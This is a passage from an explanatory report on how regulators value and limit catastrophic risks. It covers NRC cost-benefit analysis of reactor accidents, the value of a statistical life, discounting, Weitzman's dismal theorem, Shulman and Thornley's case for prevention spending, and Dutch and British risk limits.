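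The other terms add to this. Suppose the accident would do $20 billion of damage to property outside the plant and cost the owner $5 billion on the site. (If the cleanup workers together received 20,000 person-rem, their dose would add only about $11,000, so the table leaves it out.)

| Benefit of eliminating the accident | Average per year | Present value at 7% | Present value at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
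| Public dose | $104,000 | $1.12 million | $1.56 million |
| Offsite property | $200,000 | $2.15 million | $3.01 million |
| Onsite costs | $50,000 | $0.54 million | $0.75 million |
| Total | $354,000 | $3.81 million | $5.32 million |

With these numbers, property matters about twice as much as health. The lower discount rate raises the total by only 40 percent, because 20 years is a fairly short time. The choice of rate would matter more for a new reactor that might run for 60 years.

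No single change eliminates all the risk, so few are worth close to the total. At 7 percent, a $600,000 pump that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $381,000, so the analysts would reject it. They would keep a $40,000 procedure that removed a fiftieth, because it would be worth $76,000. The NRC expects hardware to cost from several hundred thousand dollars to a few million, and simple changes in procedure to cost tens of thousands. At a plant like this one, the worthwhile changes would mostly be instructions and training.

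### Whether operators have to act

Even a clearly worthwhile change may never happen, because NEPA only requires agencies to study and disclose. The NRC expects owners to consider the changes that pass, but its safety review for licence renewal is mainly about ageing. An owner has to make a change as part of the renewal only if it helps to manage the ageing of parts that work without moving and aren't replaced on a schedule. A pump, a valve or a written procedure would not qualify, but a wall or a tank might.

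The NRC can order improvements separately, under its "backfit" rule for existing plants. Nourbakhsh explains that if a plant already has adequate protection, the NRC must show that the change would bring a "substantial increase" in safety and that this increase justifies the cost. In 1993 the commissioners defined substantial as "important or significant in a large amount, extent, or degree" and set no threshold. The $40,000 procedure is good value, but it would almost certainly not count as a substantial increase because it removes only 2 percent of a risk that the NRC already considers acceptable.

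Nourbakhsh also finds a gap in how staff usually decide what is substantial. Their screening test relies on how often the core would be damaged, so it can't assess a change that only strengthens the containment. This gap is serious for catastrophic risk because the containment can determine whether a melted core harms anyone outside the plant.

### Averages and missing costs

The formula can give the same value to preventing a bad accident and preventing a much worse but less likely one. Suppose one change prevents the accident in the worked case, and another prevents an accident that is a hundred times less likely but gives the public a hundred times the dose. The second accident would kill about 116,000 people instead of 1,160. Both changes avert 20 person-rem a year and have the same public-dose value of $1.1 million, so a reader who sees only the net values will not learn that one change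 prevents a far deadlier accident.

Equal treatment is defensible, as it was for the two invented projects with one expected death a year each, but only if the two probabilities are equally trustworthy. The dollar figure is also less suitable for large releases. The NRC intends it for low doses that cause a calculated number of extra cancers, and gives its staff guidance on when to use a higher figure. Analysts already have the probabilities and doses for individual accidents, so publishing them beside the net values would take little work and let readers judge for themselves.

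Another objection is that analysts may understate the cost of an accident outside the plant. In the worked case, increasing property damage from $20 billion to $200 billion would raise the total benefit from $3.8 million to about $23 million, and the rejected pump would be worth $2.3 million. No plausible change to the discount rate would have nearly as much effect. Some losses also have no obvious place among the four benefits. Evacuations can kill frail people who never receive a radiation dose. Japan shut down all its reactors for a time after Fukushima, and the cost of replacing one damaged plant's power doesn't include a loss that large.

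The best reply is that the cost-benefit test applies only to safety beyond the required minimum. According to Nourbakhsh, the NRC does not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, so underestimating the damage can't lower that minimum. Analysts can also vary the damage figure to see whether any decision changes, but this helps only if they try a wide enough range. If they go no higher than twice their best estimate, they will miss a tenfold underestimate.

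### A ruling on old reactors

The owners of most American reactors have renewed their licences at least once. To avoid repeating the same analysis for each renewal, the NRC uses a generic EIS, which covers the effects that many plants share. It revised this document in 2024 and again rated the environmental impact of severe accidents at older plants as "small".

In a separate rule for new reactors, NRC (2026) defines a "small" effect as one that people could not detect or that is too minor to noticeably alter any important feature of the environment. A large release of radiation would not fit that description, but the agency takes probability into account when it rates accidents, so it can rate the impact of a catastrophic accident as small if the accident is unlikely enough.

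Beyond Nuclear, an antinuclear group, and the Sierra Club challenged the rating in court, arguing that the NRC had not properly considered how worn parts and a changing climate could make accidents more likely. At the hearing in October 2025, Judge Patricia Millett seemed sympathetic. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear License Renewal Case Hinges on Scope of Future Risk* (2025) reports that she asked how a risk assessment could be reasonable if it considered past risk but not future risk. E&E News' *DC Circuit weighs NEPA challenge against nuclear licensing rule* reports that she also pointed out that a renewed licence lasts 20 years.

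On July 21, 2026, three judges ruled for the NRC in *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Judge Garcia (2026) relied heavily on the agency's margin for error. The NRC had rated the risk as small in 1996 using deliberately high estimates. Its 2024 estimates were on average about 120 times lower, even though they counted earthquakes and other outside hazards, which the earlier figures had left out. The risk would have to rise more than a hundredfold before the rating came into doubt, and the challengers did not dispute this.

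The NRC had assumed that parts would keep failing at a constant rate as they aged, because its rules require owners to monitor and maintain them. The challengers said the agency had made the same mistake in *New York v. NRC* (2012), when it cited its inspection programme instead of analysing future leaks from fuel pools. Garcia thought the new case was different because the NRC had analysed severe accidents at length and used its maintenance rules only to justify one assumption.

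The court gave even less weight to the climate argument. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) quotes the court's view that the NRC's decision not "to expend further resources" on climate change was the sort of judgment that courts must accept if it is broadly reasonable. The court took that standard from the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on the Utah railway. Beyond Nuclear's *Court says NRC doesn’t have to factor climate extremes into licensing* (2026) calls the decision a "shocking disregard" for worsening weather.

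The margin is reassuring about ageing. If every pump at a plant failed twice as often, an accident that required two independent pump failures would become four times as likely, which is still far less than a hundred times. The margin is less reassuring about flooding, which made core damage 34 times as likely in the invented reactor used earlier to explain PRA. The 120-fold figure is also an average, so some plants presumably have a smaller margin. If the analysts have overlooked a way for water to reach the generators, their estimate of the margin is wrong too.

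The bigger weakness is in the analysis of mitigation alternatives, where a hundredfold margin gives no protection. A 60 percent increase in risk would leave the "small" rating unchanged, but it would make the rejected $600,000 pump worth buying. Yet the NRC doesn't require plants that have already done a mitigation analysis to do another, and the court also rejected the challenge to that policy. An owner seeking renewal must still report any "new and significant information" it knows of, but this leaves much of the initiative with the company that would have to pay for the pump.

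### New reactors and narrower reviews

The NRC took the generic approach further in April 2026, with a rule for new reactors. It lists 119 environmental issues and settles 100 of them in advance for any project that stays within set limits on reactor design and site features. The 2024 draft required a separate study of severe accidents for each project. After public comments, the NRC moved severe accidents to the generic list and merged the analysis of mitigation designs into the same issue. If a reactor meets the limits for severe accidents, the NRC considers mitigation dealt with and requires no separate assessment of it.

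The NRC justifies this by arguing that designers of new reactors already use PRA to find weak points, and that their risk estimates are so low that hardly any extra equipment could pay for itself. If the accident in the worked case had a probability of one in 25 million, the lowest figure that Siu and colleagues report for core damage in a new reactor, eliminating it would be worth about $15,000, which is less than any pump costs. The NRC expects 45 applications over the next decade, and estimates that it and the applicants could save up to $37.7 million in total, or about $840,000 per application.

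But this makes the generic finding only as reliable as the risk estimates, and operating experience can't yet confirm estimates that low. If they were too low by a factor of a hundred, $15,000 would become $1.5 million. Design changes also cost least while a reactor exists only on paper, so it is odd to stop looking for them at that stage. The rule also fits poorly with *Limerick*, though the NRC's legal position is stronger than it was in 1989. It now has a formal regulation, a published study and limits that take account of the site, and the Supreme Court has told judges to defer to agencies.

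An opponent who wants to challenge the limits during a particular reactor's licensing has to ask the commissioners to waive the rule in that case or petition them to change it. The NRC plans to review the findings every ten years. It will still compare sites and other sources of energy case by case.

Another rule issued that month removed a check on the comparison. Since 1972, even when nobody opposed a new reactor, the official in charge of its mandatory hearing had to weigh the costs and benefits, consider reasonable alternatives and decide whether the staff's environmental review was adequate. *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (NRC, 2026) argues that no statute requires these findings and that dropping them will not affect safety. The staff still have to do their review, but no hearing officer has to reach an independent conclusion about it.

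The NRC proposed a much broader revision of its environmental rules on July 7, 2026. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, call it the agency's most significant overhaul of its environmental reviews in decades. The main change is to the meaning of "effects". According to Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026), the agency would concentrate on radiological effects it has authority to regulate and leave out others, such as dust and noise. NRC (2026) says the changes would make reviews more focused, efficient and predictable.

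A severe accident is a radiological effect, so the proposed definition should still cover it. But Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* (2026) reports that the definition would exclude effects that are remote in time or place, that come at the end of a long causal chain, or that the agency can't prevent. Most severe accidents come at the end of a long chain of failures, and wind can carry radioactive material far from the plant. The NRC probably does not mean to exclude such accidents, but a future applicant could quote those words to argue for a shorter study.

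K&L Gates adds that reviews would centre on alternatives the NRC has the authority to carry out. This should favour comparing changes to a reactor's design, which the NRC can require, rather than wind or gas. Applicants could write their own EIS under the agency's supervision, and the NRC would stop publishing drafts for public comment. Losing those comments seems unwise for rare accidents, because it is often outsiders who notice a missing scenario. Public comments on a draft led the NRC to reclassify severe accidents in April.

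States would keep some influence because developers will still need state and local permits. K&L Gates notes that some states may also be able to use federal coastal law to insist on their own environmental reviews. Those reviews could restore the study of water and wildlife, but they would be a poor replacement for the NRC's expertise in accidents.

The NRC took comments on the proposal until August 21 and scheduled the final rule for November 23, 2026. On November 3 it published a separate rule for contested hearings, where opponents can challenge an application. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that the new procedures set strict completion dates, usually twelve months for a licence renewal, and apply to cases announced from December 3. NRC staff will also no longer have to provide a hearing file. Opponents will have less time to show that analysts have undervalued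 a repair.

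## Putting a money value on a small chance of mass death

The NRC bases its price for a dose of radiation on a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $9 million. A VSL puts a value on small changes in the risk of death, not on any particular person's life. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed this approach in a 1968 essay. Before then, analysts who put a money value on a death had mostly counted lost earnings, which made a retired person's life almost worthless.

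### Where the figure comes from

Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that US agencies estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) mainly from wages, while European agencies tend to use surveys. Suppose 10,000 roofers each face an extra one in 10,000 chance of dying this year, compared with similar workers on the ground, and each earns $1,420 more for it. On average, one of them will die from the extra risk, and together they receive $14.2 million in extra pay, which is the VSL.

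The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives that figure for analyses that use 2025 as their base year. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012, and the department raises it each year to reflect growth in prices and real incomes. For 2021, the Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Health and Human Services both used about $12 million. In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission valued a child's life at twice an adult's, or up to about $26 million. It dropped the practice in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

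To put a value on a small risk, an analyst multiplies:

benefit = number of people × cut in each person's risk × VSL

If a stockpile of masks lowered each of 330 million Americans' yearly risk of dying in a pandemic by one in a million, it would save 330 lives a year on average, worth $4.7 billion. That is $14.20 per person, which most people would plausibly pay.

Wages are an imperfect guide to how much people value safety, because a roofer may not know the job's risk or may have no other job offer. The figure also depends on income, since richer people can pay more for safety. US agencies generally use one average for everyone in the country, but a pandemic would also kill people in other countries. An analyst has to decide whether to count foreign deaths at the American figure, at a lower one or not at all.

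Some economists prefer to value years of life. The economist Kip Viscusi estimates $600,000 to $800,000 per year of life at a 3 percent interest rate, according to the abstract of a new paper reprinted in *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (Solum, 2026). At those values, the remaining life of someone with forty years left is worth about $14 million to $18 million, and that of someone with ten years left about $5 million to $7 million. By this measure, the 1918 influenza, which killed many young adults, was far worse than a virus that killed the same number of people in their eighties.

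### Discounting

Many of the benefits of preventing a catastrophe arrive decades after the bill, so the choice of rate matters more than it did for a reactor with 20 years left to run. With a yearly discount rate r and a benefit that arrives in t years:

present value = benefit ÷ (1 + r)^t

Suppose a better seal on a waste store would save 1,000 lives fifty years from now, worth $14.2 billion at today's value of a statistical life (VSL). The present value of that benefit is $5.3 billion at a discount rate of 2 percent a year and $480 million at 7 percent. If the seal costs $1 billion, its benefits exceed its cost only at the lower rate.

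The usual defence of a high discount rate is that money has other uses. A government that invested the $480 million at 7 percent would have $14.2 billion in fifty years and could spend it on saving lives some other way. This argument is reasonable for a leaking waste store, but it assumes that the economy will still be able to pay the return. It is weakest for the worst outcomes, because a disaster that killed a large part of the population would also destroy much of the fund.

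People also tend to value safety more as they get richer, so letting the VSL grow with future incomes offsets part of the effect of discounting.

### When everyone could die together

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is a rate for small changes in risk, and the number of people at risk does not affect whether each person can afford it. The VSL therefore still applies when a whole population faces a small risk, even though nobody could pay the total for every life. Multiplying $14.2 million by 330 million Americans gives $4.7 quadrillion, roughly 150 times what the US economy produces in a year.

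| Cut in one person's risk of death | Payment implied by a VSL of $14.2 million |
|---|---|
| One in a million | $14.20 |
| One in 10,000 | $1,420 |
| One in 100 | $142,000 |
| Certain death avoided | $14.2 million |

Somewhere between the second and third rows, the formula starts to give amounts that most people could not pay. Most people could still pay the amount it gives for a programme that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000, which is the same amount each person would pay for a safer car that cuts their own risk of death by one in 10,000.

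The usual value of a statistical life (VSL) may be too low for mass death. When a roofer dies, his children, his town and his country carry on, and the wage he accepted reflects that. He might want much more to accept a risk that would kill all of them too. Shulman and Thornley add that the EPA and the British Treasury have both recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents, because cancer is a worse way to die. They suggest that the same reasoning applies to deaths from nuclear winter and engineered disease.

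The main reason for caution is that people are bad at valuing tiny risks. In surveys, they often offer to pay nearly the same amount for one risk reduction as for another ten times as large. Analysts mostly extrapolate the value of a one-in-a-million reduction in risk from larger risks at work and on the road.

### Circular A-4

In Circular A-4, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells US agencies how to do these calculations. Under the September 2003 version, agencies should report results at discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. For rules with economic effects of more than $1 billion a year, they must also formally analyze the probabilities. If the science is too uncertain for that, they may present a few scenarios without saying how likely each one is.

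Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes this guidance as vague and probably behind the state of the art even in 2003. The guidance does seem to leave out the hard part, which is how much weight an official should give a terrible scenario when it comes alongside a mild and a medium one, with no probabilities attached.

OMB revised the circular in 2023. Xie notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the default discount rate rose from 1.7 percent in the April draft to 2 percent in the final November text. The final text also kept a recommendation on giving more weight to gains for poorer people, and gave analysts more scope to account for risk aversion. Risk aversion is people's willingness to pay extra to avoid a gamble, which an average doesn't capture.

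Accounts differ on whether experts supported the revision. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, from EDGI, an advocacy group that tracks federal websites, claims wide backing for the 2 percent rate among economists and philosophers. But *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, by one of the nine peer reviewers, reports that most of the nine thought the proposed change to the discount rate was ill-advised. They were commenting on the draft, which had a lower rate of 1.7 percent, and this may explain a little of the difference.

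OMB's 2023 revision of Circular A-4 lasted about fifteen months. In the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), President Trump told OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, which OMB did on February 12. EDGI objects that the law requires peer review for such guidance and that nobody reviewed the reversal. That September, EPA told users of its air pollution model to enter discount rates of 7 and 3 percent instead of 2 percent.

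The White House list of memoranda shows no newer version of the circular through June 2026. OMB (2026) published new discount rates in March, but they apply to leases and similar purchases, not to regulations. An agency that wanted the better seal would therefore report two present values, $3.2 billion at 3 percent and $480 million at 7 percent. The $1 billion price falls between them.

### Break-even analysis

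The 2003 circular offers one useful tool, break-even analysis, for when a number is missing. The analyst works out how large the missing number must be for the measure's benefits to equal its costs, then asks whether it is likely to be that large.

Shulman and Thornley cite costs for a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a proposed network that would monitor American rivers and wastewater for signs of a spreading pathogen. It would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. With the set-up cost spread over ten years, the total is about $12.2 billion a year. They also cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. So the network breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of such a pandemic by

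$12.2 billion ÷ $16 trillion ≈ 0.00077

or about 0.08 percentage points. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, a chance of 1 percent a year. The network would have to prevent about one in thirteen of them, or make all of them about a thirteenth less costly. That seems achievable if governments act on the warning, though a sensor in a sewer doesn't make a vaccine.

Using a threshold avoids having to guess the probability of an unprecedented event. But a threshold is decisive only if it lies well outside the range of plausible probabilities. Ron Fouchier and his critics disagreed by a factor of 40 million about the chance that a laboratory would start a pandemic, and almost any threshold would fall within a range that wide.

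### Posner and the particle collider

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, Richard Posner, a federal judge known for applying economics to law, used dollars to answer Adrian Kent's question of how small the risk from the Brookhaven collider had to be. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which he regarded as conservative, and assumed a one in 10 million chance of disaster for each year of operation:

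$600 trillion × 0.0000001 = $60 million a year

Posner weighed this risk alongside the collider's ordinary costs and a guess at the value of its research, and found that even so small a risk could make the collider a bad investment. The benefits were as hard to price as the danger, because knowledge of the early universe has no market price.

His estimate of the cost of extinction comes to $100,000 for each of the roughly six billion people then alive, a small fraction of any agency's value of a statistical life (VSL). Changing one input at a time shows how much the answer depends on each.

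| Yearly chance of disaster | Value per person killed | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 million (Posner) | $100,000 (Posner) | $60 million |
| One in 50 million | $100,000 | $12 million |
| One in 10 million | $7 million | $4.2 billion |
| One in a trillion | $7 million | $42,000 |

An expected loss of $4.2 billion a year would have made the collider impossible to justify, while a loss of $42,000 would have been negligible. The probability of one in 50 million is the cosmic-ray limit that Kent criticized. The other probabilities, including Posner's, are assumptions. Posner's calculation shows that a chance of one in 10 million is not automatically negligible, but it doesn't show that the collider was too dangerous to run.

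### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Posner multiplied a finite loss by its probability. But in a 2009 paper on climate change, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed that under some conditions the expected loss is infinite. He called the result a "dismal theorem".

A simplified version needs only doubling and halving. Imagine a series of ever worse disasters, each of which leaves people half as much to live on as the one before, and suppose that each is twice as bad. The first does 1 unit of harm and has a probability of one in 1,000. If each disaster in the series is half as likely as the previous one, the expected harm is

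1 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.0005 + 4 × 0.00025 + … = 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.001 + …

and the sum grows without limit. If each disaster is instead a tenth as likely as the previous one, the terms shrink quickly (0.001, 0.0002, 0.00004 and so on) and add up to 0.00125.

The theorem needs two conditions. The first is a "fat tail", meaning that probabilities fall too slowly as outcomes get worse. Weitzman thought this was natural for a problem with little data. Even if temperatures follow a normal bell curve, scientists estimating its width from a few observations should allow for the chance that it is much wider than they think, which fattens the tail. The second condition is that harm has no upper bound. Weitzman used a standard formula in which the harm from losing income rises towards infinity as income falls towards zero. Strictly, his theorem shows that the amount people should give up today to secure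 one more unit of future income becomes infinite.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under these special assumptions. The second assumption implies that society should give up nearly everything to remove the tiniest chance of ruin. People don't behave like that, since they accept a small risk of death when they cross a road. Nordhaus also pointed out that the same reasoning would apply to asteroids and other remote dangers. If several dangers all have infinite expected losses, a government with a limited budget can't use the calculation to decide which to deal with first.

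A cap on what people will pay makes the total finite, since nobody can give up more than they have, but the total then depends on the cap. In the fat-tailed example, stopping after ten disasters gives an expected harm of 0.01, and stopping after twenty gives 0.02. With the thin tail, the expected harm is 0.00125 either way. Weitzman accepted that some bound must exist and compared it to a VSL for civilization as a whole, but he thought any estimate of it would be very uncertain.

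Even ten halvings would leave people with about a thousandth of their present income, and they would starve long before that. So the infinity seems to come from the formula, not from anything that could happen to people. But Weitzman's more practical point still holds. With a fat tail, an analyst who leaves out the worst cases because they are unlikely may leave out most of the expected harm.

### Several catastrophes at once

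Agencies usually evaluate each danger separately. In the 2015 paper *Averting Catastrophes*, the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that this can give the wrong answer when the dangers are large, even if each study is correct.

They measure the benefit of eliminating a catastrophe by the share of its consumption, w, that society would give up forever to be rid of it. The cost, τ, is also a permanent share of consumption. With a common assumption about how much people dislike losses (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), each catastrophe has a benefit B = 1/(1 − w) − 1, and society should choose the set of catastrophes to eliminate that has the highest score:

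score = (1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) × (1 − τ₁) × (1 − τ₂) × …

Suppose society would give up 20 percent of its consumption to eliminate the threat of a terrible virus, and the same share to eliminate the threat of nuclear war, and that eliminating either would cost 18 percent of consumption. Each benefit B is then 0.25. Doing nothing scores 1, eliminating one threat scores 1.25 × 0.82 = 1.025, and eliminating both scores 1.5 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 1.009. If each threat were studied separately, eliminating it would look worthwhile, but society would be better off eliminating only one.

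People who would pay 20 percent to remove either one of two threats would pay only 33 percent, rather than 40, to remove both, because each payment leaves them poorer and removing one threat changes what removing the other is worth.

The result would matter for a proposal to give up a whole technology, but it matters less for the measures governments normally consider. A programme that costs $40 billion a year takes about 0.13 percent of the US economy, and at that scale two programmes hardly affect each other's costs. Some interactions also have the opposite effect. One stock of masks protects people from both natural and escaped viruses, so a study of either threat alone would undervalue it.

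### The case for spending more

Shulman and Thornley argue that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more catastrophe prevention than the US government pays for. They try to make this case without relying on infinite losses or the fate of future generations. Longtermists, who think that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, often argue for preventing catastrophes because extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that if this argument were the basis of policy, governments would have to impose severe burdens on people today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

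They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people and take their starting probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord. His figures for the next hundred years are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Together, these give a risk of about 1.85 percent per decade. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such an event within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

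Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that includes vaccine research, better laboratory safety, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than nine billion people in the world, a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine Americans, so each American's risk would fall by about 0.055 points. They use the lowest VSL in the Transportation Department's 2021 range, discount at 7 percent, and assume that all the benefits arrive after ten years:

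0.00055 × 330,000,000 × $7,000,000 ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Counting only them leaves $517 billion in benefits, still more than the cost. The authors think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, a 3 percent discount rate and the department's main VSL, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost. The economist Charles Jones has made a similar calculation for AI alone.

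They use a cautious value of a statistical life and a cautious discount rate, and they leave out foreign lives and smaller disasters. The weak point is their estimate that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. To defend it, they ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but it means removing about a twentieth of the total risk. Their preferred figure of 0.5 points would mean removing more than a quarter, which is a lot to expect from $40 billion a year.

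The answer also depends on Ord's figures. If the true risk is a tenth of his estimate and the package still reduces it by a twentieth, the benefit under the cautious assumptions falls to about $65 billion and the package fails the cost-benefit test.

Another problem is that a package can pass a cost-benefit test even if parts of it would fail on their own. By Shulman and Thornley's own accounting, about 94 percent of the money would go to preventing pandemics, but more than half of the risk in Ord's figures comes from AI. If most of the benefit came from the $10 billion for AI safety, that would be a good reason to spend only the $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley have a good answer in this case. They argue that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves by preventing disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The measures cost less than $32 billion a year, so they need only lower the yearly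 chance of such a pandemic from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. This is probably the best argument in the paper, because it uses a disaster that has already happened.

### Invented probabilities

A sceptic could say that all these calculations are guesswork expressed in dollars. Posner picked a probability of one in 10 million, and Shulman and Thornley picked one in 1,000. Different numbers could reverse either conclusion, and a reader who sees only the final dollar figure may mistake it for a measurement. Even Legal Planet, which calls for agencies to analyse such risks better, concedes that decision theorists have not agreed on how to handle catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

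Shulman and Thornley reply that their estimates don't need to be accurate, because it is often enough to know that a risk exceeds some low value. Declining to estimate a risk also implies a probability, as when an agency omits the risk from its EIS. Posner suggested calculating the implied probability by dividing what a government spends on preventing a disaster by what the disaster would cost. A government that spends $1 million a year on preventing a disaster that would cost $1 quadrillion is acting as if the yearly chance were one in a billion. Similarly, an official who accepts Shulman and Thornley's other inputs but rejects their package must think the package has less than about a one in 1,600 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

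EPA faced a similar problem in January 2026, though with ordinary air pollution instead of catastrophes. In a rule on gas turbines, it stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) quotes the agency as saying its old methods had given the public "false precision and confidence". Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* counters that regulatory analysis has always involved uncertainty, and that EPA was abandoning its own guidelines and OMB's.

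EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, promised that the agency would still consider lives saved. Mother Jones' *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, says it has not. According to the article, EPA no longer estimates how many deaths a rule would prevent, and has extended this practice to other pollutants and to rules on vehicles and power plants, while still counting what the rules cost industry. If that is right, EPA is implicitly valuing those lives at zero when it compares costs and benefits.

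A health benefit with no dollar value in a cost-benefit table counts as zero only if the table determines the pollution limit. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that Congress wrote the Clean Air Act so that EPA would set pollution limits without weighing industry's costs against a money value for health. White House orders, not the Act, require the cost-benefit analysis. If EPA follows the Act, a missing dollar figure should not by itself weaken a limit.

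## Limits on risk that do not depend on a cost-benefit balance

Like the Clean Air Act, some other laws limit a danger without first requiring an estimate of what the limit is worth in money. Some rules set a maximum probability for an accident. Others put the burden of proof on whoever creates the danger, or require officials to avoid the worst outcome however unlikely it is.

The simplest limit caps the risk to any one person. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2009) found that European countries were converging on a rule that an industrial site should not expose any member of the public to a yearly chance of death above one in a million. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* calculates that living with that risk permanently would shorten an average life by about one day, while a yearly risk of one in 1,000 would shorten it by more than three years.

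Limiting the risk to each individual is a reasonable way to protect the people who live closest to a site. But it ignores how many of them there are, so a site that could kill ten people and one that could kill ten thousand can both meet the limit.

### Curves for large accidents

Some regulators therefore add a limit based on an FN-curve, a graph of how often (F) a site is likely to have an accident that kills N or more people. They draw a limit line on the same graph, and the site's curve has to stay below it. Dutch regulators first drew such a line for filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas, and later applied it to all sites covered by the EU's law on major chemical hazards. The formula is

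maximum frequency = 0.001 ÷ N² per site per year

| Deaths in one accident | Maximum yearly frequency | Deaths × frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | One in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 or more | One in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 or more | One in a billion | 0.000001 |

The permitted frequency falls a hundredfold each time the death toll rises tenfold. A rule that weighted every death equally would divide by N instead of N², and the last column would stay constant.

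This aversion to large accidents can lead to more deaths. Suppose a company can store gas at one large depot, where an explosion would kill 1,000 people, or at ten small ones, where an explosion at any one would kill 100. If the large depot would explode once in 100 million years, it breaks the limit, although it would kill only 0.00001 people a year on average. If each small depot would explode once in 10 million years, all ten meet the limit, but together they would kill ten times as many people on average.

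The Dutch government has not applied the principle everywhere. *How safe is safe enough?*, a Dutch thesis, points out that the country's cost-benefit analysis of flood defences gives every death the same weight. The North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. The industrial formula would allow an accident of that size about once in three billion years, which no dike could guarantee. The thesis argues against using one rule for both industry and floods, on the grounds that people who call for uniform criteria confuse equity with efficiency. This argument has some merit, since a gas depot endangers its neighbours for someone else's profit, while a dike protects the people behind it.

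People dread large accidents more than small ones, which helps to explain the steep line but doesn't justify it. The better defence is that a stricter limit allows for the wider damage a very large accident does and for the greater doubt about how often one will happen. But squaring N is an arbitrary way to allow for these, and it leads to limits that nobody can check, such as one in a billion.

### Gross disproportion

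British safety law relies less on fixed numbers. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes the usual three regions of risk. Regulators treat the highest risks as unacceptable and the lowest as broadly acceptable. The site's operator must make risks in between "as low as reasonably practicable".

The courts gave the phrase "reasonably practicable" a demanding meaning in a 1949 case about a coal mine. The judgment, which HSE (the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator) quotes in its guidance, requires employers to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. An employer may refuse a precaution only by showing "a gross disproportion between them".

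American analysts at the NRC would reject the $600,000 pump because it brings only $381,000 of benefits. A British owner would probably have to buy it, because a cost of 1.6 times the benefits is hardly a gross disproportion.

But the test still measures the gain by expected harm, so it requires little spending to prevent very rare disasters. Eliminating the accident in that case was worth $3.8 million at a probability of one in 100,000 a year. At one in 10 million it would be worth $38,000, and even an owner who had to spend ten times the benefit would spend only $380,000.

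Only the upper boundary, above which a risk is intolerable, is independent of cost. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the framework from nuclear power to other industries. It is usually quoted for the benchmark that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The Dutch formula sets a limit 500 times stricter for the same accident, at one in 2.5 million a year.

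British regulators have also been reluctant to act solely because an accident could kill many people. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites, describes a policy of not enforcing cuts in risks that are "purely societally based", where the concern is the number of people who could die together rather than the risk to any one of them. HSE instead asks owners to take cheap measures voluntarily.

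The gross disproportion test may now change. In 2011, a judge in the UK's highest court called it an "unjustified gloss" on the law. In November 2025, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed requiring only what is proportionate to the risk. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, welcomed the proposal and notes that his law firm had suggested essentially the same test.

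The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promises to define the test in legislation, aiming to finish by the end of 2026. The government also planned an expert panel on what counts as tolerable in the nuclear industry. It complains that the nuclear regulator's target for public exposure is 0.02 millisieverts a year, when the average person in the UK receives 2.6 from all sources. The target does look excessive. But if the new definition requires only that cost and benefit be roughly in line, the pump may no longer qualify. The old test's bias towards safety was useful for rare accidents because estimates of their probability, and so of the benefit of preventing them, are so unreliable.

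### The NRC's safety goals

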